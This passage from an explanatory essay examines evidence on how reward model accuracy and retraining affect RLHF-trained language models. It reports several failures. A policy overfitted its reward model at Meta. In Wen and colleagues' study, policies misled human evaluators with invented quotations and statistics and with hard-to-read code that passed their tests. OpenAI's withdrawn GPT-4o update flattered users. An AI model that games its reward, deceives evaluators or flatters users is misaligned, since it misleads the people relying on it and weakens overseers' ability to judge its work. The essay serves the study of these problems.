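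$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the model that wrote the responses. A pair that the current policy is twice as likely to generate gets twice the weight. After each retraining, the KL penalty also measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one.

An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the comparisons and judged the results. On Reddit summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model once raised this win rate to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%. In another run, with GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

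Most of that improvement may come from moving the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from the better reward model. In a separate set of runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the reference point with the original reward model won 67.5%, and the full method with one retraining won 68.6%. The weighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. With a second retraining the full method reached 71.7%, so retraining probably did help, but each figure comes from a single run.

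For Meta's hypothesis, this means that a series of updates can improve a policy partly by letting it move further, without making the reward much more accurate. Anyone who compared only the first and last versions would attribute both effects to retraining.

More frequent updates do not guarantee stability either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared several training schedules, with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the simulated rater. One schedule retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 new choices, using all the data so far. It clearly outperformed a single round of training on the same number of choices.

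Another schedule updated both models after every 64 choices. It also did better than the single round, but only after the researchers corrected a problem they call "tanking", in which performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier snapshot avoided it, but both gave worse results than adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which is the method Asghari and colleagues chose. Updating the reward model every 64 choices was therefore not enough by itself to keep the policy improving, though they do not establish whether the collapse came from errors in the reward model or from unstable training.

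### A later Meta system with human raters

The best source of evidence from people is another Meta project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta retrained the reward models on new comparisons during the project, and annotators chose the more engaging of two responses. The goal was enjoyable social chat, so the results may not apply to a general assistant.

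Before the public launch, annotators compared each new version with the previous one, a comparison the Llama 2 paper does not include. They slightly preferred the newer version each time, at rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. The reward models had predicted rates between 53.6% and 57.6%, which was too high in every comparison.

Some of this gap may come from counting the higher-scoring response as the winner however small its lead, as in Anthropic's test. The reward models also judged replies to stored prompts, while the annotators held live conversations. The live comparisons were fairer than Anthropic's in one respect, because each conversation continued from a randomly chosen response instead of the one the annotator preferred.

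The project also supports the premise behind Meta's hypothesis, that reward models go out of date. Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on comparisons from four periods in late 2024. The table gives the models' accuracy on comparisons from live conversations.

| Newest data in the reward model's training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
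| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

On batches newer than its training data, a reward model was barely better than guessing at predicting which response people preferred. Near-ties cannot fully explain this, because accuracy on a batch rose to between 63% and 67% once Meta added that batch to the training data. However, the product and its users' conversations changed between batches, as well as the policy.

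Regular retraining still did not prevent overoptimization. Version 12's win rate on user traffic, as judged by the reward model, jumped to 70.7%, while successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%. On Meta's internal traffic, its win rate fell to 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, the share of people who used the characters hardly changed, but engagement among those users fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model.

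Here a second reward signal did reveal the problem, as Meta had hoped its general reward model would for Llama 2. The two signals came from different conversations, so they may have been more independent than two reward models trained on overlapping datasets.

Meta now treats a large gap between the two signals as a warning. It also aims for a reward model win rate of about 60% over the previous version, with a ceiling of 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again. But Meta had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12, partly to reduce a surge in emoji, so it is unclear how much the ceiling contributed to the recovery.

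## Later tests of reward models and of human ratings themselves

Touvron and colleagues assumed that a more accurate reward model would directly make Llama 2-Chat better. This is true only if policies trained against a more accurate reward model get higher human ratings and those higher ratings reflect better answers. The reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly concern differences between reward model scores and human ratings. Raters can also misjudge quality, which comparing reward scores with ratings cannot reveal. Researchers have since studied both problems.

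### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of one language model, each with a different public reward model, and let visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the results.

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and used it to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses. For every prompt, its top-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without sampling new responses during training. Apart from noise, only the reward model could make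 the nine trained copies differ.

The voting ran for six days in September 2024. Voters learned which models they were comparing only after they had voted. The 12,190 votes also covered three unmodified Llama models, so each model appeared in about 2,000 comparisons. The table combines the resulting ratings, on an Elo-type scale, with each reward model's results on two tests, taken from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' shorter account of the same work. Both tests use older Chatbot Arena votes on hard prompts. Accuracy is the share of individual votes that the reward model predicted correctly, and rank correlation measures how well it ordered 20 well-known language models.

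| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy (95% interval) | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (original Llama) | 1178 (1168–1187) | | |
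| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that voters liked no better than the original Llama, although all nine predicted human votes better than chance. The best policy led the original by 38 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Larger reward models did not consistently do better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model clearly beat its 20-billion-parameter one.

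### Which metrics predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics for each reward model across various domains and checked how closely each tracked the policies' Arena scores. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor. Their overall evaluation reached a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy, with a peak correlation of 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak.

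Rank correlation, by contrast, was almost unrelated to the votes. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 language models better than any other reward model in the table, yet it had the lowest accuracy, and the policy trained with it did not improve on the original. A reward model can rank finished models well and still be poor at training one. Its mistakes on single responses can cancel out in the ranking because each model appears in many comparisons, but they don't cancel in the same way when a policy learns from individual pairs.

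Frick and colleagues also tested whether reward models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones on questions with checkable solutions. Average results on these tests correlated well with the votes, and mathematics was the most informative single subject, but accuracy on human votes correlated better overall. OffsetBias's ability to pick correct answers may explain its good result. On hard prompts, it predicted votes slightly less accurately (59.1%) than NaiveVerbosityModel (59.8%), a baseline that, judging by its name, favors long responses. But OffsetBias picked the correct answer 64% of the time, compared with 46% for the baseline, and more often than any other reward model except the larger Athene.

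All these correlations come from only nine reward models. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 therefore runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and domain, so the highest of these noisy correlations is likely to be too high. For the accuracies in the table, the correlation with Arena score is about 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which several of the paper's authors had helped develop.

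The selection of reward models may have pushed some correlations the other way. Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Among these models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The experiment included no bad reward models, so it did not test whether RewardBench can separate good ones from bad ones.

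The use of DPO also limits the result. Each reward model labeled one fixed batch of responses from the original Llama, so the policy could not find new responses during training that the reward model scored too highly. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization and may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Why accuracy is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model works for training. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

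A simplified policy shows why. Suppose it has one adjustable number for each possible response *y*, and that these numbers set the probabilities π(*y*) through the usual exponential formula. Training in very small steps, without a KL penalty, then raises the average reward at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2\le \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r),$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. If its responses all get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, and true quality hardly changes either.

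Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely responses 1, 0 and −1, and a second scores them 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Both have the same accuracy, but true quality initially improves only a tenth as fast with the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by ten would fix this toy case. In practice, a reward model may separate responses widely in general but give nearly equal scores to those a particular policy tends to write. Razin and colleagues also caution that inflating the scores can cause other problems.

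"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" relates training speed to the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's own responses. It proves that, for ordinary language models, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the lower bound ten times longer. For a simplified kind of policy, it also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good response a much higher score than everything else, so the policy quickly learns to produce that response. Because the variance depends on the policy's responses, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

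To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models. ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment, supplied the "true" reward, so no people rated these policies. Five of the six reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The researchers made the sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. It was 100% accurate, but training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did.

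After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is due largely to the sixth reward model, which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow. With only six reward models, one such case has a large effect. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

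Accuracy mattered more as training went on. For the first couple of passes, training on some inaccurate reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, whose scores varied less. With enough training, their gains in true reward leveled off sooner and could reverse. High variance in a reward model's scores makes a policy learn faster, even when the model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

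Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This supports Llama 2's claim for the versions trained on best-of-*n* responses, but the claim is less well supported for the final PPO stage.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast between best-of-*n* and PPO on a larger scale. In their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to questions from standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results.

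They then used 17 of the reward models for PPO, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Benchmark scores helped identify the weakest reward models but were little help in distinguishing the rest. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, whose scores were close to the 60.3 that DPO had achieved with the same preference data.

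Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO. They were built on a different starting model than the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model. Chatbot Arena votes do not show the same pattern. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 failed to improve a Llama 3.1 policy, while InternLM2-7B, from another family, helped. DPO may be less sensitive to such a mismatch, or nine reward models may be too few to reveal the pattern.

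The tests of these policies were automatic, so the results reflect skill at set tasks more than what people prefer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also uses different measures for reward models and policies. The best listed reward model agreed with human judgments 81.2% of the time on a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The policies trained with the new reward models then did better than others on automatic chat benchmarks. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows whether people would prefer the new policies.

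Two papers from 2026 report weak links between reward model accuracy and training results. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts alone predicted the trained policies' performance poorly. A score that also counted the quality of the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance on one benchmark. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, such as a preference for confident wording, may fail once a policy exploits that reason.

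*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on three benchmarks with how the policies trained with them using PPO rank. The rank correlation was 0.03 and 0.14 for the two older benchmarks and 0.37 for the paper's own. All three values are possible when ranking six items. If there were only six reward models, even 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

The best evidence from human ratings in this period is still Meta's CharacterFlywheel project. Annotators slightly preferred every new version, but by less than the reward models had predicted. Together with the Chatbot Arena votes, this suggests that an accurate reward model is useful but is not a reliable guide to how much improvement people will notice.

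### When approval rises and correctness does not

All these comparisons with people use votes and annotators' choices as the standard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested that standard on tasks where they could check the answers. For each policy, they compared the reward used in training, the share of outputs people judged correct, and the share that were actually correct.

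In one task, the policy answered questions with two possible answers about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to read the question, passage and argument and decide which answer was right. In the other task, the policy wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the programs on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after RLHF.

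The researchers trained the question-answering policy with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The correlation between this rule and evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves.

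| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

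Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. When the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

The figures for that reward model suggest that evaluators also became worse at recognizing correct answers. Approval rose by 6.0 points and errors rose by 15.6 points. If correctness had stayed exactly constant, these changes would mean that wrongly approved answers rose by 10.8 percentage points as a share of all outputs, while rightly approved answers fell by 4.8 points. The overall approval rate does not show this because it combines the two.

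The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained policy's outputs, so a few easily misled people cannot account for the result.

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs. On a question about how moving money toward open-access journals would affect publishing, the policy chose the wrong answer both before and after training. Its argument was loose and general before training, but afterward it invented quotations with precise economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running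 tests and less on reading the code. One such program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

A developer running a snapshot test on these policies would have seen reward and human approval rise together, with no sign of a problem.

When the researchers trained policies directly on correctness, more answers were right, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the policy had no incentive to explain itself well, and evaluators often marked its answers "unsure". Human ratings would have undervalued this policy, although they overvalued the others.

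### Criticism of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll use the code from Wen and colleagues' paper to dispute its title's suggestion that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the paper's training setup made misleading behavior much more likely.

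During training on the reading questions, neither reward model was given the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The policy was given only about the first 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, that was too little to determine the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. On those questions, the policy could do little except guess and make the guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

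They then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model and gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training. But they had also switched to a newer language model, changed the reward model's instructions and asked the policy to reason before answering. When they kept those changes but cut the passages short again, the policy learned little, though its correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the lost accuracy, but the original pattern also depended on the older model or the prompts.

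In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or the task-specific reward model and collected no new human judgments.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, since real raters also lack the time to check long texts. However, the paper does not describe the cuts and presents the setup as a standard pipeline. The criticism is a strong reason not to use the paper's figures to estimate how often normal RLHF produces misleading models. It weakens the finding about raters less, because the evaluators had the full passage and still approved many more wrong answers from the trained policies. It is unknown whether approval would also rise more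 than correctness in the corrected setup.

### Ratings of things people have no view on

Persuasive errors bias ratings in one direction, so adding more raters of the same kind would not remove the bias. Ratings can also be close to arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses. The paper suggests that people may have no real preference about a stock greeting or a routine factual reply but give a number when asked.

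Different people may also use a scale differently or care about different qualities, so the spread alone does not prove that they had no preference. The paper proposes asking each person for the same rating twice. If someone's answers change at random, the rating probably does not reflect a stable view. Unlike persuasion, random answers do not push a policy toward a consistent error.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

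In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

The update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

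The expert testers' doubts were vague. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk before, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI overruled the testers because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

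The training helps explain the misleading test results. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward flattery, a policy trained on their ratings will flatter them, and the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that uses those ratings. Two reward models with shared errors create a similar problem, but here the error came from people's ratings.

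OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A flattering reply can please someone in the moment and still serve them badly, and a rating given right after the reply captures only whether it pleased them.

OpenAI's account is a company's early explanation of its own mistake. It contains no reward scores, win rates or sample sizes, so readers cannot tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the thumbs signal contributed. It also omits how often expert testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, which would help readers decide how much weight to give such doubts. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block releases over behavior problems, even when A/B results look good.
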